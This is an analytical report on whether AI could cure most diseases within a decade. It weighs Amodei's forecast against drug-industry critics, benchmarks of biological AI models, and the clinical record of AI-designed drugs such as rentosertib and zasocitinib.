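Extrapolating from one century to the next can also produce strange results. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so Amodei suggests that a compressed twenty-first century could double it again, to 150. He concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing childhood deaths and that slowing ageing would need quite different treatments.

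### What Hassabis, Musk and Haas predict

News reports often group Amodei with other optimistic technology leaders, but only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has predicted anything close to the same outcome. In 2025, according to 新浪财经's *诺华驳斥AI行业“五至十年内攻克癌症”的乐观预期* (2026), he said AI might find ways to defeat all diseases in as little as ten years. His prediction covers far more than Amodei's four diseases, and its ten years end in 2035. But it is also more cautious, because Hassabis said "might" and because finding a cure comes well before a disease disappears.

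He has shortened his forecast for AI itself. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, was two to three years away. Earlier in the year he had said three to five, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In June he spoke of a century of change within a decade, which resembles Amodei's compressed century but refers to society as a whole. If his latest forecast is right, artificial general intelligence would arrive six or seven years before the end of his ten-year period for disease. In October his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, was still preparing for its first human trial.

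Elon Musk's prediction is about access to medicine. Shrivastav reports, without giving a date, that Musk suggested technology could eventually give everyone treatment as good as the US president's. Giving everyone that care would not require any new drugs, and it would not end cancer. Joe Biden received a president's medical care for four years, and a few months after he left office doctors found that he had prostate cancer that had spread to his bones.

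Rene Haas of Arm told the BBC in September 2026, "I believe in our lifetime, AI will help cure cancer" (Ingham, 2026, *Arm chief says AI will help cure cancer 'in our lifetime'*). "In our lifetime" could mean 2040 or 2080, and his prediction covers one of the four diseases. He thinks modelling how cancer affects a DNA marker is still too complex for the computers that run AI, but that better computers will solve the problem.

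Haas agrees with Amodei that AI can shorten both the development and testing of drugs. But he also sees a shortage of chips, and a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to IT之家's *Arm CEO哈斯：AI将帮助人类攻克癌症，但算力供应是瓶颈* (2026). If he is right about the shortage, it could limit how many copies of a powerful AI are available for medical research.

### Which premises the critics deny

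Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. 新浪财经 reported on 23 November that he nonetheless rejects the idea of AI conquering cancer in five to ten years. He thinks that even after a decade AI will have cut only four years from drug development. That would leave six and a half to ten years from target to approval. Even if companies saved those four years from the start, the calculation above would give at most 25 years' worth of progress by the deadline, and possibly none.

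Most critics gave their reasons in a sentence or two, so matching them to Amodei's premises takes some interpretation.

| Step in the argument | Who denies or doubts it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives within a few years | Marcus | He has long argued that language models alone will not lead to general intelligence |
| A few broad discoveries drive much of medical progress | None of them directly | |
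| Insight was the scarce ingredient | Law, Narasimhan, Ricks | Researchers have too little data and understand too little of the body |
| AI could make discoveries ten times as often | Ricks | He expects steady, incremental progress |
| The remaining delays can become short enough | Law, Narasimhan, Ricks, Yancopoulos; Wong in part | Testing in people takes years, and nobody may skip certain steps |
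| A century of progress would end these diseases | Marcus and Soriot, by implication | Cancer is many diseases, and biology is complicated |

Topol and Lauterbach reject the conclusion as a whole, and Kirchuk doubts it.

The objection that researchers know too little is less damaging to Amodei than it sounds, because he agrees that good data is scarce and replies that AI would invent the tools to collect it. To answer him, Ricks and Law would have to show that those tools will also come slowly. The objection about testing is more serious because it would still apply if AI made every discovery Amodei hopes for.

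Leiden's objection is harder to assess. Vertex tried about 50 AI companies, which according to Shrivastav had 10,000 compounds to analyse, and their failure is good evidence about the tools they were selling. Amodei could fairly answer that none of them was selling a virtual biologist, but he can't show that one would do better until somebody has one.

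## How much of human biology is known

A virtual biologist, like other AI models, would have to learn from what people have recorded, such as books, computer code and measurements. Ricks, Law and Narasimhan think that people have recorded very little about how the human body works, and that a model trained on so little cannot predict what a new drug will do in a patient.

Better prediction would save a great deal of time. Nearly all drug candidates that fail in human trials looked promising in cells and animals, and a company that could identify these failures beforehand would run far fewer trials.

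### Estimates of 5%, 10% and 1%

Narasimhan has made the argument most fully. 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026) traces his remarks to a *Financial Times* article of 23 November. He thinks people in technology treat disease as an engineering problem, whereas doctors and drug companies know how poorly they understand the body, according to *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026). He estimates that they understand about 5% of how it works. Programming and language are far better understood, he said, so AI models can learn and predict far more in those fields.

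Ricks estimated that 10 to 15% of human biology is known. He gave the figure in an interview for the podcast Cheeky Pint, recorded about a year before 新浪科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026) reported it on 8 October 2026. That report described the interview as recent, which made it sound like a reply to Amodei's September forecast. In the interview, Ricks mentioned a supercomputer that Lilly expected to finish by the end of the year, and Lilly was already running it when the report appeared.

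Patrick Collison, one of the hosts, had asked Ricks about two doubts that the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe often raises: that AI does little to help researchers choose the right target, or to predict which drugs will harm people. Ricks answered that AI probably needs a much more complete record of biology to train on, like the one it already has for language. Until people know far more, he said, the machine is "not going to be good at all". He put the level of knowledge it would need at "way above 50%". In another podcast in early 2026, which Fortune (2026) reported, he said that models are "not particularly good" at questions of biology or chemistry because they learn from human language.

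| Estimate | Who | When and where | Share of what | In answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15% | Ricks | Autumn 2025, Cheeky Pint | Human biology that people know | A question about what AI can't yet do for drug research |
| Under 1% | Law | 11 November 2026, X | Biology for which data exists | The captioned clip of Amodei's prediction |
| About 5% | Narasimhan | 23 November 2026, *Financial Times* | Processes in the body that people understand | Forecasts that AI will cure cancer in five to ten years |

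None of the three explained how he arrived at his number, and Ricks introduced his with "I don't know". Nobody has a list of everything that happens in the human body, so nobody can work out what share of it biologists understand.

According to Novartis' *The future of medicine is here*, medicines can significantly affect less than 10% of the 7,000 to 8,000 known human diseases. Most known diseases are rare, so the figure is little help with the four that Amodei named. Approved drugs act on roughly 700 of the 20,000 or so proteins that human genes encode, or about 3.5%, but biologists know a great deal about many proteins that no drug acts on.

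Law may have been counting experiments. Switching off each of 20,000 genes in each of about 400 types of human cell would take 8 million experiments, and switching off every pair of genes would take about 80 billion. By that count Law is certainly right, and will still be right in 2100. But a model doesn't have to be trained on every case. People have written less than 1% of the possible twenty-word English sentences, yet language models write good new ones because those follow the same patterns as the old ones.

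The critics only have to show that the missing knowledge includes whatever determines if a particular drug works, so their case doesn't depend on the percentages. Researchers developing drugs against PCSK9 had the knowledge they needed, because mutations in a few families had already shown what the protein did. Researchers looking for a schizophrenia drug rarely have such clear evidence.

Ricks's 50% threshold isn't much of a problem for Amodei's prediction. To reach it from 10 or 15%, people would have to learn two to four times as much again as they have learned so far. Someone who believes that AI will fit a century of progress into a decade can accept the threshold and expect to pass it, even though that sounds hopeless at today's pace.

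### What AlphaFold predicts and what it leaves out

AlphaFold succeeded even though scientists knew the shapes of far less than 50% of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 shapes that laboratory scientists had worked out over five decades, sometimes taking years over a single protein. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from different species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to evolve together, they probably touch once the protein folds. In a blind test in 2020, its predictions for most proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

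Those 170,000 shapes are less than a tenth of 1% of the 200 million that DeepMind later published. AlphaFold could predict so many shapes from so few because all proteins obey the same physics and many have common ancestors. The data were also unusually clean because scientists had been putting their results into one public archive in a standard form since the 1970s. Few other parts of biology have a comparable archive.

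Drug companies also want to know much more about a protein than its shape. When DeepMind first ran AlphaFold on nearly all human proteins, in 2021, it gave confident predictions for the positions of only 58% of the amino acids. Many of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold usually gives a single shape for each protein, although proteins move, and a drug may fit only a shape that the protein takes briefly. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs.

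No version of AlphaFold predicts how much of a protein a cell will make, or whether blocking that protein with a drug will make a patient better. Researchers know the detailed shapes of the proteins that clump together in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, but they still dispute whether the clumps cause the disease.

General AI models have also become much better at designing molecules than Ricks's remark about human language suggests. Anthropic had Claude design binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target, with little human help after the first prompt, and two outside laboratories tested them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35% of its designs stuck to their targets, compared with 10 to 15% typically in the field.

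In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, the share of designs that worked ranged from 90% for one target to zero for another. Most of the targets were standard tests that protein designers have studied for years. The targets had already been chosen, and Claude was working out how to hit them. Ricks and Lowe are mostly worried about how to choose the right target.

### Checking a proof and checking a drug

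The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. Nobody had proved it before, so Claude cannot have learned the proof from a textbook. This shows that missing knowledge doesn't always stop an AI. In mathematics, though, the definitions contain everything relevant to the problem, so no undiscovered fact about the outside world can make the answer wrong. Mathematicians can also write a proof in a formal language, in which each line must follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a computer can check every line to confirm that the theorem is true.

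Automatic checking lets a model guess, find its mistake and try again thousands of times a day. During training, it also lets the model's makers set millions of problems without a human to mark them. Computer code has much the same advantage, because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checking probably explains Narasimhan's contrast between biology and code better than his 5% figure does.

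Researchers can only find out whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease by giving it to patients and waiting. Tests in mice and in cells in a dish are quicker, but their results are often wrong. A drug based on faultless reasoning can still fail because of a liver protein that nobody considered. A computer model of a cell that reliably predicted results in seconds would be the closest biologists could get to the software that checks mathematical proofs.

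### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

Several groups have tried to build such a model. At any moment a cell is copying some of its genes into RNA, which carries their instructions to the rest of the cell, and machines can count those copies in individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT, two of the best-known models, were each trained on the counts from about 30 million cells. Their makers hoped the models would learn how genes influence one another and could then predict what a cell does when someone switches a gene off, which is roughly what a drug does when it blocks the protein that the gene encodes.

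To test this, researchers use CRISPR to switch genes off or turn them up in living cells, then count the RNA. They train the model on some of the results and compare its predictions for the rest with a crude guess.

In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared five cell models and two other deep-learning systems with a crude guess. In one dataset, scientists had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The crude guess added the effects of the two single genes, ignoring any interaction between them, and had a smaller error than every model.

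The three researchers also tested predictions for single genes that the models had not seen. One of the simple methods they used for comparison was to guess the average effect of all the genes in the training data. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) reports their finding that none of the seven systems was consistently better than the simple methods.

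Newer tests have produced only slightly better results. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) compares models on identical sets of genes in K562 cells, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells. All the models' predictions correlated only modestly with the real changes, and the task was especially hard when the data covered the whole genome. In one data set, systems that represented each gene by what scientists had written about it did particularly well at predicting which genes would respond. The critics would expect that, since those systems drew on the most human knowledge.

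More data has not solved the problem so far. The Arc Institute in California trained its model STATE on data from more than 100 million cells that scientists had disturbed, mostly with drugs. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes COMPASS, a much simpler method that splits the effect of each change into a part specific to the cell type and a part common to all types. COMPASS predicted effects in unfamiliar cell lines better than STATE and scGPT.

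The same paper mentions a reverse test, in which the system must identify which gene somebody altered from how the cell changed. This is closer to the search for a drug target, because researchers start with a sick cell and want to know what made it sick. Three systems built to predict the effects of altering genes, including scGPT, did hardly better than chance on this test.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports a similar weakness with simulated cells, so the messiness of real cells may not fully explain the problem. The simulated cells had only 128 genes, and the researchers had set the connections between them. The model learned to tell the effects of different genes apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 out of 1. Its predictions of the strongest changes were also fairly good, with a correlation of 0.70. Across all 128 genes, however, its errors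 were larger than those from guessing the average response every time.

*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. On one measure for pairs of genes, a newer model called PerturbedVAE barely beats simple addition, by 0.449 to 0.442. On another measure, of how much of the variation between individual cells each method explains, PerturbedVAE scored well and addition scored −0.98. Always guessing the average would score zero, so addition did much worse than that. Evidently a crude method can predict the average cell well but describe hardly any individual cells accurately.

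The average is also hard to beat because switching off most genes one at a time makes little difference to a K562 cell, so predicting little change is usually about right. The cell models are small, specialised programs, whereas a general model such as Claude could use simple addition whenever that works best, or send the experiment to a laboratory.

But these tests involve one or two genes, in a few kinds of cell, in a dish. A drug company wants to know what a molecule will do over several years in a person, who has hundreds of kinds of cell and may be seventy and taking four other medicines. If the best available models can't reliably predict what happens in a dish, nobody should trust their predictions about a person. Ricks, Law and Narasimhan are right about the models that exist today.

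### The enzyme system that Claude found

Amodei made his forecast on 23 September while sharing the news that Claude had found a new enzyme system. Jiemian News reports that he hopes faster basic research will lead to new drug targets. The discovery does not prove the doubters wrong, because the enzyme system is not itself a drug target and no one has shown that it can edit human genes, although news reports compared it with CRISPR.

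Claude found the enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched a massive DNA database (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). The search focused on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of what cells normally do (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, 2026). The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for closer study (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*, 2026).

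Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that one agent then noticed a pattern of repeats in the DNA "by eye", without special software for finding them. CRISPR is named after similar repeats. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

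Experiments have confirmed much less than the comparison with CRISPR might suggest. Human scientists did all of the laboratory work, and they don't yet know what the system does. Its novelty is also disputed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that a biologist in Copenhagen says his team had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. If he is right, that would weaken the claim to have been first, but it would also suggest that the agents showed good judgement, because they picked out of 3,500 candidates something that specialists had thought worth four years of study. The controversy had reached American television news by 8 October (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

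The discovery does count against one part of the critics' argument. The DNA was already in a database, and almost nobody had noticed what was special about it. Biologists have collected far more data than they have understood, so a model can find new things in existing data. But the DNA did not reveal what the system was for. Biologists were in a similar position in 1987, when they had seen the CRISPR repeats but could not explain them. They should get an answer sooner this time, because they learned from CRISPR what to test for.

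### Producing the missing data

Amodei's virtual biologist would choose its own experiments, so it would not have to wait for people to record more biology. The choice matters a great deal because there are 80 billion pairs of genes and cell types to test. A model can predict the results of many possible experiments, have a laboratory run those with the least certain predictions, correct itself using the results, and repeat the process. A few thousand well-chosen experiments might improve the model more than a million random ones.

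Ricks, one of the critics, called on Cheeky Pint for robots that run experiments day and night to produce training data, and thought the US National Institutes of Health should be organising this. Lilly and Nvidia have since announced a joint laboratory, according to a 新浪科技 report, which dates the announcement to January 2026 and says they plan to spend up to $1 billion on it over five years. Robots there will run experiments, the results will improve the AI models, and the models will propose further experiments.

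Anthropic is also spending money on biology outside the computer, so it plainly doesn't believe that Claude can learn biology from books alone. In February it announced partnerships with two large research organisations, according to Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. In April, according to R&D World, it paid about $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person company that makes AI tools for finding drug targets and planning trials. The research group behind the enzyme discovery started work in the spring and has its own laboratory.

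Robots are better suited to filling gaps in what is known about cells than about people, because scientists may not switch off a gene in a healthy volunteer to study the effect. But many people have natural mutations that switch off a gene, as with PCSK9, and some of them are in collections such as UK Biobank, which holds the genetic data and medical records of half a million volunteers. Drugs whose targets have this kind of genetic support are about two and a half times as likely to win approval as drugs without it. AI could start searching such records for more targets now.

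Even when a broken gene protects people from a disease, a drug that imitates its effect may fail to treat the disease because patients take it too late. People who inherit the broken gene have lived without its protein since before birth, whereas a patient may start taking the drug at 65, when much of the damage is done.

Narasimhan doesn't deny that researchers can fill the gap. According to 赵, he told the *Financial Times* that he and the AI industry disagree about how long it will take. On that account, the dispute is more about how quickly laboratories can run experiments than about how much people know today. The speed of experiments depends partly on how fast cells grow.

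### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Researchers have often found good drugs without understanding the disease. In the late 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the urine of manic patients was making them ill. He injected guinea pigs with various substances to test the idea, and noticed that lithium made them strangely calm. He tried it on himself and then on ten manic patients, who improved, some dramatically. Cade's theory was wrong, but lithium remains one of the best treatments for bipolar disorder, and psychiatrists still argue about how it works.

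Ricks's own company, Lilly, has profited from similar luck. In Thompson (2026), *Why AI Is 'Not Particularly Good' at Curing Disease*, he describes the origin of drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone. The natural hormone lasts only seven or eight minutes in the body, too short for a practical drug. In the late 1980s John Eng, a doctor in the Bronx, found that a lizard called the Gila monster makes a version that lasts eight to ten hours. Lilly and a partner turned it into a diabetes drug. Lilly's 2007 annual report featured a patient whose friends had noticed that she was losing weight. Drugs of this type now bring in about half of the company's revenue.

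They also seem to make some people drink and smoke less. Ricks called this the strangest effect of all and said that "no one would've hypothesized that at the beginning". His scientists are still trying to explain it. Ricks thinks people know only 10 to 15% of human biology, but that did not prevent his company from growing rich on effects nobody had predicted.

Diabetics who took GLP-1 drugs had developed dementia less often than others, so Novo Nordisk tested one of these drugs, semaglutide, against Alzheimer's disease in two Phase 3 trials with 3,808 patients. Some of the biological signs of Alzheimer's improved, but the patients declined about as fast as those on placebo, as 新浪科技 notes. By then millions of people had taken semaglutide and scientists had known for years which protein it acts on, but they still needed the trials to find out that it didn't slow the disease.

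Drugs discovered without a theory of how they work, such as lithium, support Amodei's prediction less than they seem to. Cade needed no theory because he could try lithium on patients within months, under rules no hospital would accept today. The less a company understands about a drug, the more it has to rely on trials, and trials are the part of drug development that AI speeds up least. An AI could suggest ten thousand substances as promising as lithium was in 1949, but doctors could test only a few of them on people.

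Narasimhan accepts that if researchers could convince regulators that they can predict how a drug will behave in people, regulators might ask for less testing, which could shorten trials. He doesn't expect this to remove the need for tests in animals and then in people. He hopes that over the next ten years AI will help raise the success rate of drug candidates from 8% to 12%. That would produce 50% more drugs from the same number of candidates, but 88 out of every 100 would still fail.

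## What AI-designed drugs have achieved so far

According to 东方财富网, Jeff Leiden argues against the AI optimists by citing about 50 AI companies that analysed some 10,000 compounds for Vertex without finding a usable drug. 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026) adds that the data belonged to Vertex and that Leiden thinks AI does not work on its own. According to the article, he was answering Amodei's September forecast that most diseases would be cured in five to ten years, not the claim about 90% of diseases that Ramesh mentions. But 金融界 labels the article as AI-generated, so its details need some caution.

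### Fifty companies and no drug

Neither account gives the date of the test, names the companies or describes their software. There were hardly fifty AI drug companies in the world before the mid-2010s, and trying so many must have taken Vertex a long time. Many of the companies probably used much weaker software than today's.

It is also unclear what Leiden means by a usable drug. If he means one that has helped patients in a trial, almost no company could have met that standard, because an ordinary drug takes seven to ten years to get from a target to the end of Phase 2. If he means a substance worth testing in animals, the companies' failure is far more embarrassing.

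Vertex's collection of ten thousand compounds is also small. An old industry rule of thumb is that chemists go through 5,000 to 10,000 compounds for every drug that reaches the market. By that rule, the collection would contain one or two future drugs on average, and could easily contain none. If it contained none, having fifty companies search it instead of one would make no difference. Neither account mentions how Vertex's own chemists did with the same data, which would be a useful comparison.

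Leiden (2026) gives a better reason for doubt in *Vertex's executive chairman*, an essay about Vertex's research published in Fortune on 22 November. He writes that the company, which he joined in 2009, had spent two decades on 20 programmes and produced one breakthrough, which a competitor's drug soon made obsolete. When he and his colleagues examined why so many drugs failed, they found that the chemists had usually hit the target, but it was the wrong target. Vertex now works only on targets that genetics or existing drugs have already confirmed, and Leiden credits this for its unusually high success rate in trials. If he is right about the cause, even very good software for sorting through compounds would not have solved the problem.

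### Target, molecule or both

It therefore matters whether AI chose a drug's target, designed its molecule or did both, but the label "AI-designed" doesn't distinguish these cases. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a review from May 2026, notes that companies use such labels loosely, both for drugs where AI only helped to find a first promising compound and for drugs where it drove the whole discovery process.

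Counts of AI-designed drugs vary by source. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers, cites an estimate of more than 173 programmes in human trials in early 2026, but warns that the estimate's publisher used its own classification. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Their count stops at the end of 2023, so later growth explains some of the gap between the two figures. Even the 75 include vaccines, old drugs that AI matched to a new disease, and drugs for which AI found only the target.

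Few drugs have both a target found by AI and a molecule designed by AI. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, as the first of these to show signs of benefit in Phase 2.

The number of approvals also depends on whether old drugs with new uses count. In July 2026 IntuitionLabs counted no approved AI medicine, which is correct for new molecules. But in February 2020 researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing drugs that might help against Covid, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill sold by Eli Lilly. Large randomised trials showed that it saved lives, and US regulators approved it for hospital patients with Covid in 2022. This success came quickly because doctors already knew the drug was reasonably safe.

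The label "AI-designed" may soon be meaningless if it covers any use of AI. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, says the company already uses AI "for everything", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. By that definition, every new Pfizer drug would soon be AI-designed.

### The drugs that have reached patients

These are some of the best-known cases.

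| Drug | Disease | What software contributed | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Target and molecule | Promising Phase 2a; Phase 3 registered |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Molecule | Two successful Phase 3 trials |
| Intismeran autogene | Melanoma | Choice of tumour targets for each patient | Successful Phase 3 trial |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Match between an old compound and the disease | Dropped after Phase 2 |
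| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Target | Failed in an early trial |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Dropped after Phase 1 |

Rentosertib is the drug closest to what Amodei has in mind. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs for no known reason. Many patients die within five years of diagnosis. Insilico's software compared data from patients' tissue, identified the protein TNIK as a new target for this disease, and generated molecules to block it. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the time from choosing the target to refining the molecule at about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. Phase 1 began in 2021.

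*Redefining drug discovery* reports that 71 patients at 21 sites in China took part in Phase 2a. They took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Doctors follow this disease by measuring how much air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. According to IntuitionLabs, that volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the best dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

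Any gain is surprising, because the existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and Insilico designed the trial mainly to test safety. Results on the breathing test also vary from day to day, so a few good or bad days could explain much of the difference. IntuitionLabs reports that Insilico has registered a Phase 3 trial with 320 patients, which should settle whether the gain is real.

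AI cut about three years from Insilico's work on its drug before clinical trials. The drug has since taken about five years to get from the start of Phase 1 to the point of entering Phase 3, compared with three to four for an ordinary drug, so it has already lost about one to two of the years it gained.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it by simulating how many possible molecules would bind to a protein called TYK2. Much of that software calculates physical forces instead of learning from data, so some chemists would not call the drug AI-designed. The Japanese company Takeda paid $4 billion for it. In December 2025, Takeda announced that the pill had worked better than a placebo in two Phase 3 trials with about 1,800 patients, and that it planned to apply for approval in the United States. More than half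 of the patients who took the pill had skin at least 90% clearer after 16 weeks.

People had chosen zasocitinib's target, the protein TYK2, though. Genetic studies had already linked it to psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a pill against it since 2022. Zasocitinib shows that software can help chemists design an excellent molecule once they know which protein to target, which few of Amodei's critics would deny.

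The successful Phase 3 trial in melanoma, a skin cancer, is harder to classify. In a treatment from Moderna and Merck, software chooses up to 34 mutations from each patient's tumour for a vaccine that trains the immune system to attack cells carrying them. Patients also take Keytruda, an existing cancer drug. This year the companies announced that the combination had met its goals of delaying the cancer's return and its spread to distant organs. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes this as decision-making for individual patients rather than wholesale drug development. That seems a little ungenerous, since the software's choices determine what goes into each injection, but scientists worked out the vaccine's general strategy themselves.

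The failures are just as varied. Recursion, a company in Utah, photographs millions of cells and uses AI to search for drugs that make sick cells look healthy again. According to Rogelberg's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), the company shelved three drug candidates in May 2025 to cut costs after merging with its rival Exscientia. Rogelberg suggests that the field's slow progress may have little to do with the limits of the technology.

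Recursion's setbacks were scientific as well as financial. The company tested its most advanced drug candidate, REC-994, in a Phase 2 trial of 62 patients with clumps of leaky blood vessels in the brain. Scans after a year showed signs that the higher dose might shrink the clumps, but longer follow-up did not confirm this. REC-994 is an old chemical that Recursion had matched to the disease, so its failure is evidence against the company's way of finding treatments, but very weak evidence against AI's ability to design molecules.

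Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to find a target for ALS, but its drug did not get past an early trial. Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo designed DSP-1181 with AI and dropped it after Phase 1, although it seemed safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* points out that companies often make such decisions for commercial as well as scientific reasons.

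### Good molecules, average results

Individual cases can support either side, so the rate at which AI-designed drugs pass each trial phase is more useful evidence. The usual figures come from Jayatunga's group, and reviews published this September and October still rely on them. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives industry averages of 52% for Phase 1 and 28.9% for Phase 2. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives 40 to 65% for Phase 1 and about 40% for Phase 2.

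| Phase | AI-designed drugs that passed, to end of 2023 | 95% confidence interval | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 29% to 40% |

Confidence intervals calculated for this report from the counts alone suggest that luck is unlikely to explain how well AI-designed drugs did in Phase 1. The Phase 2 sample has only ten drugs, so the true success rate could be anywhere from less than half the industry's to nearly double it.

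Even the Phase 1 advantage may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes stick to well-understood biology and chemistry, where a drug is less likely to prove unsafe. The figures also depend partly on what companies chose to disclose, and companies are more likely to announce good news than bad.

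*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, cautions that the sample is small and not random. It still infers from the difference between the phases that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules, which helps them pass Phase 1, but no better than people at choosing targets, which matters most in Phase 2. That fits Leiden's experience at Vertex and may well be true, but ten drugs are too few to prove it. AI may not have chosen the targets for some of them.

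An advantage in Phase 1 alone would still raise the approval rate considerably. If AI-designed drugs pass Phase 1 88% of the time and have average success rates after that, about 14% would win approval. The rate for the industry as a whole is 8.1%, and Narasimhan hopes AI will raise it to 12% over the next ten years. If the drugs also pass Phase 2 40% of the time, the share rises to about 19%, though at least four in five would still fail. These estimates are probably generous, because they assume that the extra drugs getting through Phase 1 are as likely to work as the others.

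Bender and his co-authors, writing in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, call the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". David Shaywitz, one of the co-authors, describes their argument in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). They modelled the effect of improving the speed, cost or success rate of each stage of drug development by the same amount, and found that raising the success rate in Phase 2 would help most. Much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data on that. Public databases already list more than a million such molecules, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market, so finding more molecules faster is a modest gain.

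### Isomorphic Labs has money but no trials

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Demis Hassabis founded in 2021, has more money than almost any other company in the field but has treated no patients. On 17 November it announced that it had raised $5 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), bringing the total from its three announced rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

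Isomorphic Labs' software builds on AlphaFold. It predicts how a molecule fits a protein and estimates how tightly the two will bind, so chemists can decide which molecules are worth making. The company reports good preclinical results in cancer and immune disease, and Hassabis speaks of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials". The company had not begun any clinical trials as of 4 December, according to the MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America summarises.

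Dubach, in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, observes that Isomorphic leads on computational benchmarks but trails on clinical progress, and that it lacks the laboratories that Insilico and Recursion own. Isomorphic may be more selective about which drugs it tests in people. It is about to start its first trial five years after its founding, which is not slow for a drug company but is slow given its founder's view that AI could cut drug discovery to weeks.

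If Isomorphic starts its first trial in early 2027 and development goes at the usual pace, it could have an approved drug between mid-2033 and early 2035. That is before Amodei's deadline, but most drug candidates fail, so the company would need to have many in trials by the end of the decade.

The $5 billion also doesn't show that the drugs will work, because investors have been badly wrong about this field before. Bell (2026) reports in *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public* that Exscientia's shares had lost about 80% of their initial price by the time it agreed to sell itself to Recursion. Recursion's shares first sold for $18 and were just under $4 this October.

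### Drugs begun with weaker AI

Amodei could reasonably reply that most of this record comes from old technology and is a poor guide to what current AI can do. Rentosertib was in human trials by 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and Insilico designed it with a kind of neural network that has since gone out of fashion. The software of 2019 would be a similarly poor guide to how well AI can program today.

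New technology takes a long time to affect trial results. AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024. A company that started designing a drug with it that month and worked as fast as Insilico would have had a candidate in late 2025. The drug would be finishing animal tests about now and would reach the end of Phase 2 around 2030. So the poor record of AI-designed drugs is very weak evidence about what Claude or Isomorphic's software can do, and Leiden is wrong if he thinks his fifty companies are conclusive evidence.

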